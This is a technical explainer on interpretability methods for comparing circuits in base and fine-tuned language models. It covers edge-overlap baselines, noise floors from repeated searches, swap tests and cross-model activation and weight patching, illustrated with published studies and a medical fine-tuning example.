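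Failures can also make the faithfulness score unusable. If the base model cannot distinguish metformin from amoxicillin, b and b′ are almost equal and the formula divides by nearly zero. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where the full model scored almost the same on one version of a task as a model with no circuit intact. Resampling the test examples could then change the same circuit's estimated faithfulness by about 122 percentage points.

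### Edge overlap, chance and the cut-off

Once each model has a circuit, the usual measure of edge overlap is the Jaccard similarity. For circuits with edge sets A and B,

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Node overlap is the same ratio computed over components instead of edges. In a matched pair, an edge in the adapted model corresponds to the edge between the same two positions in the base model.

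Keeping the top 5% of edges in each version of a 32,000-edge model gives two circuits of 1,600 edges. If the two selections were independent, each edge in the first circuit would have a 5% chance of being in the second. The circuits would then share about 80 edges, and their Jaccard similarity would be 80/(1,600 + 1,600 − 80) = 0.026. If they share 800 edges, half of each circuit, the similarity is 800/2,400 = 0.33.

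An overlap of 800 edges is far above chance, but two circuits can exceed chance while sharing few of their edges. Hanna and colleagues calculate the probability of a given overlap from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes random draws without replacement. In this example, 110 shared edges would occur by chance less than once in a thousand draws, even though the Jaccard similarity would be only 0.036.

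Circuits for unrelated tasks in the same model give a stricter baseline, because some edges, such as the one from the input to the first MLP block, matter for many tasks. Hanna and colleagues found edge overlaps of 0.05 to 0.15 for most pairs of tasks in GPT-2 small, and about 0.4 for versions of the later-year task that differed mainly in format. Compared with these figures, an overlap of 0.33 would suggest that the two mechanisms are related. It would also show a change only if the difference between the circuits exceeded the noise floor, which is the difference found between two searches when the mechanism has not changed.

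The cut-off affects all these values. With 32,000 edges and circuits of equal size, chance alone gives the following overlaps:

| Cut-off | Edges in each circuit | Shared by chance | Jaccard by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 320 | 3 | 0.005 |
| 5% | 1,600 | 80 | 0.026 |
| 20% | 6,400 | 1,280 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 16,000 | 8,000 | 0.33 |

A Jaccard similarity of 0.33 is strong evidence of a relationship at a cut-off of 5%, but not at 50%, because two random halves of the edges would overlap about that much. Real agreement also varies along the ranking of edges. Suppose the base and adapted models have the same top 400 edges but differ further down. Their Jaccard similarity is 1 at a cut-off of 400 edges, could be 0.33 at 1,600, and is 1 again if the researcher keeps every edge.

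Kong and colleagues varied the cut-off between 50 and 1,000 edges. On the later-year task, the overlap between Qwen2.5 and Dream ranged from 0.29 to 0.43 and was lowest at 1,000 edges. On the name task, it was also lowest at 1,000 edges, at 0.193. But when they instead corrupted the name prompts with the other name already in the sentence, the overlap rose from 0.136 at 50 edges to 0.390 at 1,000. A larger cut-off can therefore raise or lower the overlap, depending on the prompts, so a single value is hard to interpret without knowing the cut-off and the type of corruption.

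Circuits chosen by faithfulness instead of size may also have very different sizes, which keeps their Jaccard similarity low even when the larger circuit contains most of the smaller one. In a second experiment, Punzo and colleagues replaced the nouns that could complete each sentence with names of people, places, organisations, products and works. Llama's original circuit had 16,806 edges and its new one had 1,358. The original contained 94% of the new circuit, but their Jaccard similarity was 0.075. When the team compared equal numbers of edges, the similarity rose to 0.452. A researcher who saw only the 0.075 might conclude that Llama used an almost entirely different mechanism for names.

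### Why components can agree while their edges differ

Node overlap is usually higher than edge overlap, partly because a model has far fewer nodes than edges. GPT-2 small has 158 nodes, counting its heads, MLP blocks, input and output. The animacy circuit from its own prompts includes 109 of them. Two random sets of 109 nodes would share about 75, which gives a Jaccard similarity of 0.53. A node overlap of 0.6 between circuits of this size is therefore weak evidence of a common mechanism.

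The same components can also pass information along different routes. Suppose that in the base model, the input goes to a head, then to MLP block 5, then to MLP block 8, then to the output. In the adapted model, the head connects directly to block 8, which still connects to the output, while block 5 reads from the input and writes directly to the output. Both circuits contain the same five nodes, so node overlap is 1. They share only two of the seven edges found in either circuit (input to head, and block 8 to output), so edge overlap is 0.29.

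In the three arithmetic tasks that Wang and colleagues highlight, the rate of change between fine-tuning checkpoints, relative to the initial circuit, was two to three times as high for edges as for nodes. They take this as evidence that fine-tuning mainly rewires existing components. That may be right, but some of the gap follows from how the circuits are defined, since a component stays in the circuit until it loses all its connections there. They also had no control model trained on other data, so it's unclear how much of the rewiring was specific to arithmetic.

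Component overlap can fall below edge overlap with a stricter cut-off for components. When Kong and colleagues compared only the 100 most important components of Qwen2.5 and Dream on the name task, the component overlap was 0.105, while the edge overlap was 0.193.

A component can appear in both circuits with the same edges and still have a different function in each model. An edge's score measures how much the edge matters, but not what information it carries. Ranking by absolute value also ignores the sign, so an edge that supported "diabetes" in the base model could oppose it in the adapted model and still be included in the circuit.

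On the name task, Kong and colleagues looked at which tokens the most important components favoured. Their examples from Qwen2.5 were heads that favoured people's names, such as "Dan" and "Ben", while those from Dream were MLP blocks that favoured other proper nouns, such as "Browser" and "Kremlin". In the other pair, LLaMA-2 and its descendant DiffuLLaMA, important heads still favoured people's names, although edge overlap was only 0.088, less than half that between Qwen2.5 and Dream. These are selected examples, and the team projected the components' outputs onto the vocabulary without intervening on them. Still, the examples are a reason not to treat edge overlap as a measure of preserved function.

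The size of the nodes matters even more for detectors. Most of these searches treat a whole MLP block as one node. If medical training turns one neuron in block 8 into a drug-name detector, and block 8 was already in the base model's circuit, the edges may not change. High overlap therefore can't rule out a new detector inside a block. To find one, the researcher would have to use individual neurons as nodes, which greatly increases the number of edges.

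### Running one model's circuit in the other

The swap test checks whether the edges selected in one model also support the task in the other. The researcher lists the edges in the base model's circuit, keeps those edges intact in the adapted model, and corrupts the rest. The list contains only the edges' positions, so the adapted model uses its own weights and activations throughout.

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), which compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, measures the result as the circuit's performance in a model divided by that of the full model:

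$$\text{Faithfulness}(C, M) = \frac{F(C \mid M)}{F(M)}$$

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* transfers a circuit from one version of a task to another and compares it with the circuit found directly on the target version, using the same test examples for both. The same comparison works between models. Suppose that, in the adapted model, its own circuit has a faithfulness of 0.88, the base model's circuit reaches 0.80, and random edge sets of the same size reach 0.03. The base model's circuit falls short by only 0.08, so its edges support most of the adapted model's behaviour. If the base model's circuit reached only 0.25, the adapted model would need edges outside that circuit.

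The researcher also tests necessity by corrupting only the base circuit's edges in the adapted model. If the logit difference falls from 4.0 to −1.5, the adapted model depends on those edges. If it falls only to 3.2, the model can perform the task through other edges. The researcher should then repeat both tests with the adapted model's circuit in the base model, because a circuit can transfer in one direction but not the other.

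Hanna and colleagues found such an asymmetry between two tasks in GPT-2 small. In one, the model names the country of a given capital, and in the other, it names the category of a thing, such as "gems" for diamonds. The two circuits had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. The category circuit was much larger, which probably helped it transfer, so circuits in a swap test should be the same size.

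Overlap predicted transfer fairly well across all the pairs of tasks tested, with correlations of 0.86 for nodes and 0.83 for edges. It was least useful at moderate values, and a base model and its descendant are likely to overlap moderately. One EAP circuit for the name task had zero faithfulness even though it contained at least 90% of the components in a circuit that earlier researchers had worked out by hand.

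Jaccard similarity counts every edge equally, but a few edges can account for most of the behaviour. In all four models that Punzo and colleagues studied, corrupting just the 20 highest-ranked edges reduced faithfulness below 0.1. In Qwen, corrupting any of the other sets of 20 edges they tried left faithfulness at 0.583 or higher. Two circuits of 1,600 edges that shared all but those top 20 would still have a Jaccard similarity of 0.975.

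Two models can also have a low overlap and still share edges that a task depends on. Qwen2.5 and Dream had an overlap of 0.193 on the name task, which means that they shared about 324 of their top 1,000 edges. When Kong and colleagues disabled the shared edges, accuracy fell to 28.1%. When they disabled the same number of unshared edges, accuracy was still 92.4%.

*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) applied the swap test to base models and their instruction-tuned versions. Anchoring is the tendency of a model's estimate to move towards a number in the prompt. Within a single model, the circuits for low and high anchors had only moderate Jaccard similarity when each kept 5% of the edges, but each worked well on the other's prompts, and random edge sets did much worse. Circuits for high anchors often transferred between base and instruction-tuned models about as well as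 circuits transferred between low and high anchors within one model. Transfer was less consistent for low anchors and for small circuits. A medical circuit that fails the swap test at 1% of the edges might therefore pass at 5%, so the test needs to be run at several cut-offs before a failure counts as evidence that the adapted model uses new connections.

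## How much circuits differ when the model has not changed

In the running example, the medical circuits of the base and adapted models each have 1,600 edges and share 800, for a Jaccard similarity of 0.33. Suppose the researcher repeats the search in the base model with new prompts of the same kind and finds another 1,600-edge circuit, which shares 1,000 edges with the first. The similarity of the two base circuits is 1,000/(1,600 + 1,600 − 1,000) = 0.45. The adapted model's circuit lacks 800 of the first base circuit's edges, but the second base circuit lacks 600 even though the model has not changed, so only the other 200 could be a sign that training changed the circuit.

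The overlap between repeated circuit searches in one model is the upper limit on the similarity to expect between two models. Published values for this overlap range from above 0.8, in the animacy circuits of Punzo and colleagues, to below 0.1. A similarity of 0.33 between models would be far below the first value but above the second, so researchers can't take the upper limit from another study.

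### Repeating a search with new prompts

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, measured this variation on a copying task. Each prompt consists of five tokens, a target token, ten filler tokens and the same five tokens again, and the model should continue with the target. The team kept this rule fixed but drew the tokens from four bands, from rarer to more common in the pretraining data. A control condition sampled tokens in proportion to their frequency. For each of the five conditions, they made three separate sets of prompts and used each set to search for a circuit in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. Their search method, ACDC, patches edges one at a time and removes those that hardly affect the output.

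| Model | Jaccard, same band, new prompts | Jaccard, different bands |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 |

Word frequency has a small but statistically reliable effect on which edges the search selects. Circuits from reruns within one frequency band differ almost as much as circuits from different bands. Someone who compared a single rare-word circuit with a single common-word circuit in the 1.4B model would see an overlap of about 0.37 and might report two mechanisms.

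The circuits also functioned similarly. In the 1.4B model, only 21 to 27% of edges appeared in all three searches within a band, yet across the five models, circuits kept 99 to 102% of their accuracy on prompts from another search. Bayat Makou and colleagues then added the edges found in only one band to those common to all five conditions. In the 1.4B model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on that band and by 0.733 on the others, so the added edges' effect was barely specific to that band. The team calls this pattern phantom specialization.

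In the 1.4B model, circuits found on rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, but circuits found on common words reached only 71.7% on rarer words. The researchers attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. This explanation is plausible because the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models on a subject–verb agreement task, where rare-word circuits were not consistently larger.

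To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the team trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token determined whether the model had to copy an answer from the prompt or recall one memorised in training. In six of the models, disabling the attention heads after the first layer impaired only copying, and disabling the MLP blocks after that layer impaired only recall. The team searched for circuits in these six. Circuits from repeated searches for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 on average, while circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.211, not far above the 0.141 expected from circuit size alone. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

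If training had completely replaced a medical circuit, the tests should show a similar pattern, with far less overlap than between reruns and little transfer. Partial rewiring would be harder to detect, and the control doesn't show how small a change the tests could detect in a large pretrained model.

### Several circuits that each do the whole task

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 small for different circuits that perform the name task. Their main method learns by gradient descent which edges to keep and sets every other edge to zero instead of giving it a corrupted activation, so the remaining edges must perform the task alone. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges.

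The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96, a Jaccard similarity of 0.041. Each ranked the right name higher on every prompt. Chen and colleagues describe the overlap as close to chance, though two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46 edges.

They also ran the search 20 times without the penalty, changing only the random starting values. The circuits averaged 987 edges, and only 20 edges appeared in all of them. That is still more overlap than chance would produce, since if each run had picked 3% of the edges independently, the expected number in all 20 would be practically zero. The team nevertheless treats the overlap as negligible. An intersection of just 11 edges kept over 90% accuracy. Three edges, which form a path from the input through the first MLP block and a single attention head to the output, kept 86.7%.

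Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two cut it to about 31%. Removing all three from the circuits already found cut their average accuracy to 52.3%, close to guessing. A new search without the three edges found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%, though it could still find working circuits when limited to one of the task's two word orders. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that no single edge is indispensable than that the circuits have no important common core.

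Another result makes it hard to treat the two large circuits as independent mechanisms. When the team removed the first circuit and kept every other edge, accuracy fell to 46%, even though the remaining edges included 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges and the second circuit could do the task perfectly alone. Either the 96 shared edges were crucial, or edges outside both circuits interfered. The team argues that both circuits are active when the model runs normally, but an optimised subnetwork that can do a task isn't necessarily the one the full model uses.

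How much the circuits differ also depends on the search objective. With Edge Pruning, another method that learns which edges to keep, the lowest overlap between two runs was 0.064 when the search optimised only for the right answer, and 0.340 when the circuit had to match the full model's probabilities for all tokens. Even with the stricter objective, the circuits differed considerably.

Even methods without random starting values gave varying results. ACDC returned different circuits when it examined the heads within a layer in a different order. The circuits averaged 353 edges, of which 174 appeared in every run. EAP gave different circuits when only the people's names in the prompts changed. Running EAP twice on identical prompts produces the same circuit, but that doesn't show how the circuit would vary with other suitable prompts.

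### Different prompts, different mechanisms

Two circuits for the same task can also differ because the model processes the prompts used to find them differently. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* examined 32 variants of four tasks in three models. For example, one variant of the name task had three people instead of two, and another used the passive voice. The team ran its transfer test on 136 pairs of variants, comparing the circuit transferred from one variant with the other variant's own circuit.

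To set a noise floor, they bootstrapped the test prompts, drawing many new test sets of the same size from the original, with repeats allowed, and recalculating faithfulness on each. They counted a transfer as failed only if the transferred circuit fell short by more than the variation across these test sets.

| Outcome of transfer | Pairs | Median Jaccard |
|---|---|---|
| Works in both directions | 43 | 0.54 |
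| Works in one direction | 86 | 0.55 |
| Works in neither direction | 7 | 0.45 |

Overlap was lowest where transfer failed both ways, but it did not distinguish the other two groups from each other. The clearest differences came from prompts that listed eight objects in boxes and asked what one box contained. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on questions about that object and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The edge overlap between circuits for neighbouring positions was 0.60 to 0.76, compared with 0.41 for the first and eighth.

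These results are good evidence that one task can involve several mechanisms, but the noise floor covers only variation in the test prompts. It leaves out variation in the search because the team didn't repeat the discovery step for this purpose. Some of the 86 one-way results might disappear if the team compared each failure with the variation between circuits from repeated searches.

A single circuit can also combine mechanisms without losing faithfulness. A circuit found in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using an equal mix of arithmetic and box questions scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the boxes, whereas the circuit found on arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on the boxes. A medical prompt set that mixes questions about doses and diagnoses could also produce a circuit that combines mechanisms. If one sample contains more dose questions than another, the circuit may change even though the model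 has not, so reruns should keep the proportions fixed.

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, avoids choosing a cut-off by keeping a score for every edge, and uses Spearman's correlation to measure how similarly two circuits rank the edges. Sun divided addition problems into 64 types by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight, and scored the edges of Gemma 2 2B on each type. Linking types whose circuits correlated at 0.6 or more gave about five groups. Problems with a longer first number fell into a different group from those with a longer second number. At a threshold of 0.4, all 64 types formed one group.

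Sun interprets the groups as real differences in computation and argues that the model does not treat addition as commutative. In support of this, swapping the lengths of the two numbers changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points in some cases. But Sun found only one circuit for each type, so we don't know how strongly circuits from repeated searches on the same type would correlate. If that correlation were only 0.65, a correlation of 0.58 between two types would be weak evidence of different computations.

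### High overlap between unrelated tasks

High overlap can be equally misleading. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied five models on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. For each task, they used 1,000 prompts and took the 10% of heads and MLP blocks with the highest scores on each prompt as that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of those circuits.

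With EAP-IG scores, a median of 88.6% of the components in each prompt's circuit also belonged to the task's circuit. The components were therefore very consistent across a task's prompts, but they were not specific to that task. Circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.56, compared with about 0.05 for two random sets that each contain a tenth of a model's components. Disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks.

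If a base model and the medical model adapted from it have a component overlap of 0.56, the shared components may be general ones that nearly every task uses, so the overlap would not show that the adapted model inherited a medical mechanism.

Circuits of individual neurons, by contrast, were specific to their task but varied widely between prompts. Disabling a task's own neurons lowered accuracy by 29.4 points more than disabling another task's, but a median of only 3.9% of each prompt's circuit recurred in at least half of the prompts. This variation matters for a drug-name detector, which might be a single neuron. However, the 3.9% figure describes circuits from single prompts, and a circuit averaged over hundreds of prompts may be more repeatable.

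Li and Subramani also compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different signal passed back through the layers. The component circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, less than EAP-IG circuits for different tasks overlapped with each other. Researchers who find the base model's circuit with one method and take the adapted model's circuit from a paper that used another could therefore mistake a difference between the methods for rewiring.

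### What the disagreement means for a claim of rewiring

Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that a difference in edges is evidence of a different mechanism only if the circuits also fail to transfer. They say the same applies to comparisons of model variants and training stages. By this standard, the cross-model value of 0.33 would not show that medical training changed the mechanism if the base model's circuit still worked in the adapted model.

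Chen and colleagues go further and regard any circuit as one of many that could explain the behaviour. If a search returns circuit A in the base model and circuit B in the adapted model, both models may contain both circuits. If A failed to reproduce the behaviour when transferred to the adapted model, that would still show that A was no longer sufficient after training, but the base model might have relied mainly on a different circuit.

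*Data-driven Circuit Discovery* gives more weight to differences between circuits, but it also relies on transfer, so it conflicts less with *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* than the titles suggest. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* varied word frequency and kept the copying rule the same, while *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* varied sentence structure, the number of items and their positions, all of which could require different processing. The data-driven results also raise the possibility that training a medical model left two mechanisms intact but changed how often the model uses each.

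Sun's approach conflicts more directly with the others. It would treat a low correlation between the base and adapted models' edge scores as a sign of different computation, without a transfer test. Because circuits vary so much between reruns, that inference needs at least a measured ceiling, meaning the correlation between reruns on the same model. Given Li and Subramani's results, the opposite claim, that the medical circuit survived training, needs evidence that the circuit is specific to medicine.

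### Measuring the noise floor

A researcher can estimate the ceiling on overlap from several sets of medical prompts with the same templates and mix of question types. Separate sets are better than bootstrap samples from one pool, which share many prompts and so make the circuits look more stable than they are. The researcher runs the same search on every set in both models, with the same cut-off and type of corruption, and calculates the overlap between each pair of circuits from the same model. If the search uses random starting values or an arbitrary order, the researcher should vary these too.

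The base and adapted models can differ in how repeatable their circuits are. Li and Subramani found that in OLMo 2 1B, the reuse of components across prompts peaked within the first 32 billion tokens of pretraining and was lower afterwards. Longer training may therefore make circuits less repeatable even without a change of domain.

When the ceilings differ, probability theory gives a limit for the comparison. Let $p_e$ be the probability that a search in the base model selects edge e, and $q_e$ the same probability in the adapted model. For independent searches, the expected number of edges shared by a base circuit A and an adapted circuit B is

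$$\mathbb{E}\,|A \cap B| = \sum_e p_e q_e \le \sqrt{\sum_e p_e^2 \;\sum_e q_e^2}$$

The two sums under the root are the expected numbers of edges shared by two reruns within the base model and within the adapted model. If those numbers are 1,000 and 900, the limit is about 949 shared edges, or a Jaccard similarity of 0.42 for circuits of 1,600 edges each. The cross-model comparison should also pair circuits from different prompt sets. If both models receive the same set, its peculiarities can lead both circuits to include the same edges, which can raise the overlap above the limit.

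The number of reruns limits how strong the evidence can be. A researcher can test whether circuits from the same model overlap more than circuits from different models by reshuffling the model labels. With three circuits per model, there are only 10 ways to divide the six circuits into two equal groups, so the p-value cannot be below 0.1. With five per model, there are 126 ways and the minimum is 0.008. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three searches, and at least five for models with a billion parameters or more. Their 75 circuits took about 736 GPU-hours with ACDC, but repeating the search takes much less compute with gradient methods such as EAP-IG.

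The researcher then needs a circuit for an unrelated task, such as the name task, found in the same way. With invented figures for that task, the scale for the example looks like this:

| Comparison (1,600 edges per circuit) | Shared edges | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 80 | 0.026 |
| Medical and unrelated task, same model | 400 | 0.14 |
| Medical task, base and adapted model | 800 | 0.33 |
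| Medical task, reruns within either model | 1,000 | 0.45 |

The medical circuits of the two models are clearly more alike than circuits for different tasks, but less alike than circuits from repeated searches on the same model. To check whether the medical circuit is specific to medicine, the researcher disables a circuit for an unrelated task and measures medical accuracy. If accuracy falls as much as it does when the medical circuit is disabled, the medical circuit consists mostly of general-purpose components.

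The unrelated task also needs a comparison between the two models. If its circuits share 1,050 edges in reruns but 850 across the models, the overlap falls by 200 edges, the same drop as for the medical task. The medical drop would then probably reflect a general effect of further training. A sibling model trained on general text provides the same check using the medical task.

If the medical circuit changes more than these controls do, the swap test can show whether the change matters. The test is best run on the edges that appear in most reruns, since many of the others depend on the particular prompts. It should keep only those edges intact, not every connection leaving the components they start from. In Pythia 1.4B, keeping all of those connections raised the accuracy of an incomplete circuit by 0.85.

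The swap result also needs a noise floor. In the earlier example, the base model's circuit had a faithfulness of 0.80 in the adapted model, and the adapted model's own circuit had 0.88. If circuits found in the adapted model with other prompt sets score between 0.79 and 0.88 on the same test prompts, 0.80 is within normal variation. Training would have changed which edges the search tends to select, but the base model's circuit would still explain the adapted model's behaviour about as well as the adapted model's own circuits do.

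## Patching activations from one checkpoint into another

Cross-model activation patching copies activations, whereas the swap test transfers only a list of edges. Patching measures how much of the adapted model's advantage passes through one component and tests whether the base model can use that component's new output.

### Running two checkpoints on one prompt

Ordinary activation patching uses one model and two prompts, while the cross-model version uses two models and usually one prompt, such as "Metformin is used to treat". The researcher runs the adapted model on the prompt and saves the output of one attention head at one token position. The researcher then runs the base model on the same prompt, replaces the same head's output at that position with the saved one, and lets the remaining layers compute as usual.

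Suppose (the figures are invented) that the logit difference between "diabetes" and "infection" is 1.0 in the base model, 3.0 in the adapted model and 2.4 in the patched base model. The share of the gain that the patch recovers is

$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{base}}}{D_{\text{adapted}} - D_{\text{base}}} = \frac{2.4 - 1.0}{3.0 - 1.0} = 0.70$$

The researcher then repeats the patch with a control model as the donor, such as the sibling trained further on general text. If the sibling's output for the same head brings the base model only to 1.3, it recovers 0.3/2.0, or 15% of the gain. Further training without the medical emphasis would explain 15 of the 70 percentage points. These shares can't be summed across components, because if one head passes its signal to another, patching either could recover 70%.

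Copying the head's output from the adapted model into the base model tests sufficiency, meaning whether the new output improves the answer when every later layer is still from the base model. Copying in the other direction tests whether the adapted model depends on the change. If inserting the base model's output lowers the adapted model's score from 3.0 to 1.4, the adapted model loses 80% of its gain over the base model. If the score falls only to 2.8, other components can supply most of the gain.

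Patching in both directions also helps reconstruct a detector's history. An ordinary patch in the base model gave zero for three of the five possible histories. The next table adds the cross-model patches, using the same invented activations and effects per unit. The neuron is assumed to be inactive on the amoxicillin prompt and to affect the logits only directly. The last two columns give the change in logit difference on the metformin prompt.

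| What training did to the neuron | Ordinary patch in base model | Adapted activation into base model | Base activation into adapted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left it unchanged | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Amplified it | 1.5 | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Connected its output differently | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Made it active after dormancy | 0.0 | +4.5 | −4.5 |
| Built it | 0.0 | 0.0 | −4.5 |

The three values in the fourth row could also come from a neuron that already promoted "diabetes" in the base model but responded to other inputs there. A successful patch into the base model therefore shows that the base model can use the signal, but doesn't show whether its own weights could have computed it.

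The result also depends on whether the researcher copies the neuron's activation or the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream. In the table, the researcher copies the activation, which the base model then multiplies by its own output weights. The vector has already been computed with the adapted model's output weights, so copying it would change the value in the last row from 0 to +4.5. The same choice arises for attention heads. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), for example, patches each head before its output matrix, so the receiving run applies the output weights.

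### Why the activations usually fit

A copied vector is useful only if it means the same thing in both models. Two models that started from different random weights could represent diabetes drugs along unrelated directions, so a patch between them might insert little more than noise. An adapted model, however, starts with the base model's directions. Replacing one would require changing the component that writes it and every later component that reads it, so most directions probably change little during training.

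Patching between checkpoints works only if the receiving model can use the other model's activations. Shared ancestry makes this likely but doesn't guarantee it, especially after continued pretraining on billions of tokens. One check is to copy a component's activations from one model into the same component of the other, using non-medical prompts on which both models predict about equally well. If this clearly worsens the predictions, the activations are a poor fit, and a failed patch on medical prompts is weak evidence about how the models process medical text.

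### Entity tracking in Llama-7B and its descendants

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) introduced cross-model activation patching in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* to explain why training on arithmetic had made a language model better at entity tracking, a task without any arithmetic. Each prompt lists seven objects in seven labelled boxes ("The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q …") and ends with "Box F contains the". The model should continue with "apple". Picking one of the seven objects at random would be right 14% of the time.

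Prakash and colleagues compared the base model, Llama-7B, with three fine-tuned versions of it. Vicuna-7B was fine-tuned on conversations with users, and Goat-7B was fine-tuned with low-rank adapters on synthetic arithmetic. The team fine-tuned the third model, FLoat-7B, on the same arithmetic without adapters.

They searched for the circuit in Llama-7B with path patching, on 300 prompts. They selected 90 heads, each at a particular token position, then removed those that contributed less than 1% to performance, which left 72. To test the circuit, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output and kept all the MLP blocks. They then tested the same 72 heads, unchanged, in the three descendants. Faithfulness here is the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's.

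| Model | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, Llama-7B's circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size had at most 1% accuracy in every model. The inherited heads therefore support most of the arithmetic models' performance, although they don't reach the full 82%.

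The circuit has four groups of heads that work in sequence. Five Structure Readers attend to the part of the prompt that describes the box in question. They pass information to 20 Position Detectors, which compute the correct object's position in the list. Seven Position Transmitters carry that position to the last token, where 40 Value Fetchers use it to attend to the object and copy its name to the output.

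To identify these roles, the team patched heads between prompts within one model. Suppose the question in prompt A is about the first box in its list, and the question in prompt B is about the third box in a different list. If a head carries a position, copying its output from A into B should make the model name the first object in B. If the head carries the object itself, the model should name the object from A, which doesn't occur in B. All 40 Value Fetchers carried the object, while 14 of the 20 Position Detectors and 5 of the 7 Position Transmitters carried the position. The Structure Readers passed none of the tests, so they are named only for where they attend. The groups kept the same roles in all three descendants.

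A separate search in each arithmetic model found a circuit of 175 heads. Each of these circuits contains 54 of the original 72 heads, a Jaccard similarity of 0.28. Prakash and colleagues describe them as approximately supersets of the original, which suggests a closer overlap, and conclude that fine-tuning added components. The circuit sizes partly reflect the team's settings, since the search started from 90 heads in Llama-7B and 200 in the arithmetic models.

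Prakash and colleagues used cross-model patching to locate the improvement. For each group in the Goat-7B circuit, they copied the outputs of the heads with the group's main role into Llama-7B on the same prompts, except for the Structure Readers, where they copied the whole group. They then did the same with FLoat-7B. Copying the Value Fetchers raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the arithmetic models, and copying the Position Transmitters closed a substantial part of the gap. They conclude that fine-tuning kept the same mechanism but improved how it handles positional information, especially when the Value Fetchers use the position to retrieve the object.

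The evidence for a common mechanism is good, but the evidence about the Value Fetchers is weaker than the full recovery suggests. These heads write the name of the object at the last token, and the Goat-7B patch replaced 56 of them at once. Their outputs would carry the right answer into Llama-7B even if all the improvement had occurred in earlier heads. The partial recovery from the Position Transmitters is more informative because those heads carry a position and not the answer. The team reports no patch with a control donor or random heads. Vicuna-7B would have been a natural control donor, since it shares the base model and hardly improved at the task.

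Part of the gain may have a different source. In the same work, the team ran the Goat-7B circuit alone in Llama-7B, with Llama-7B's own weights and activations, and accuracy rose from 66% to 77%. This closed 11 of the 16 points between the two models. Prakash and colleagues suspect that some of Llama-7B's heads reduce its accuracy. If so, fine-tuning may have helped partly by reducing this interference. The FLoat-7B circuit, however, raised Llama-7B's accuracy only to 69%.

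Prakash and colleagues limit their finding to one task and three fine-tuned models, and say that only tests on more tasks and models can show whether it is typical. Llama-7B could already track entities fairly well before fine-tuning, so the experiment was unlikely to detect an entirely new ability. Because they compared heads but not the connections between them, their conclusion is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on arithmetic changes edges more than nodes.

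### When a successful patch misleads

Patching late components such as the Value Fetchers can recover the adapted model's gain without showing where the gain originates. In the extreme case, copying the whole residual stream at the last token after the last layer always recovers 100% of the gain, because it copies the adapted model's finished prediction. A single late head may also only pass on what an earlier component detected, as in ordinary patching.

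The matching control is to copy the component's weights instead of its activation. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Weight Patching* with base models and their instruction-tuned versions. The patched component still receives the base model's inputs, so it can restore the behaviour only if the change lies in its own weights. In the medical example, if patching a head's activation recovers 70% of the gain but patching its weights recovers only 5%, the head mostly passes on a change from earlier layers.

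For an instruction to answer in English using only capital letters, activation patching in Llama 3.2 3B selected mostly attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching selected neurons in early layers. Disabling the heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring them alone in the base model recovered little of it. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. Sun and colleagues conclude that the heads collect and route a signal that the neurons supply. They mainly scored how similar an internal state was to an "instruction direction" rather than the output itself, though they also checked accuracy.

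Patching each neuron's weights separately took about 25 hours for the 3B model and 20 days for a 13B model, compared with less than half a minute for a gradient-based approximation. The approximation found 80% of the same top neurons in the 3B model but only 49% in the 13B model. Weight patching can also miss a real detector. If a new neuron depends on another new component in an earlier layer, its weights will do nothing in the base model because the input they need is missing.

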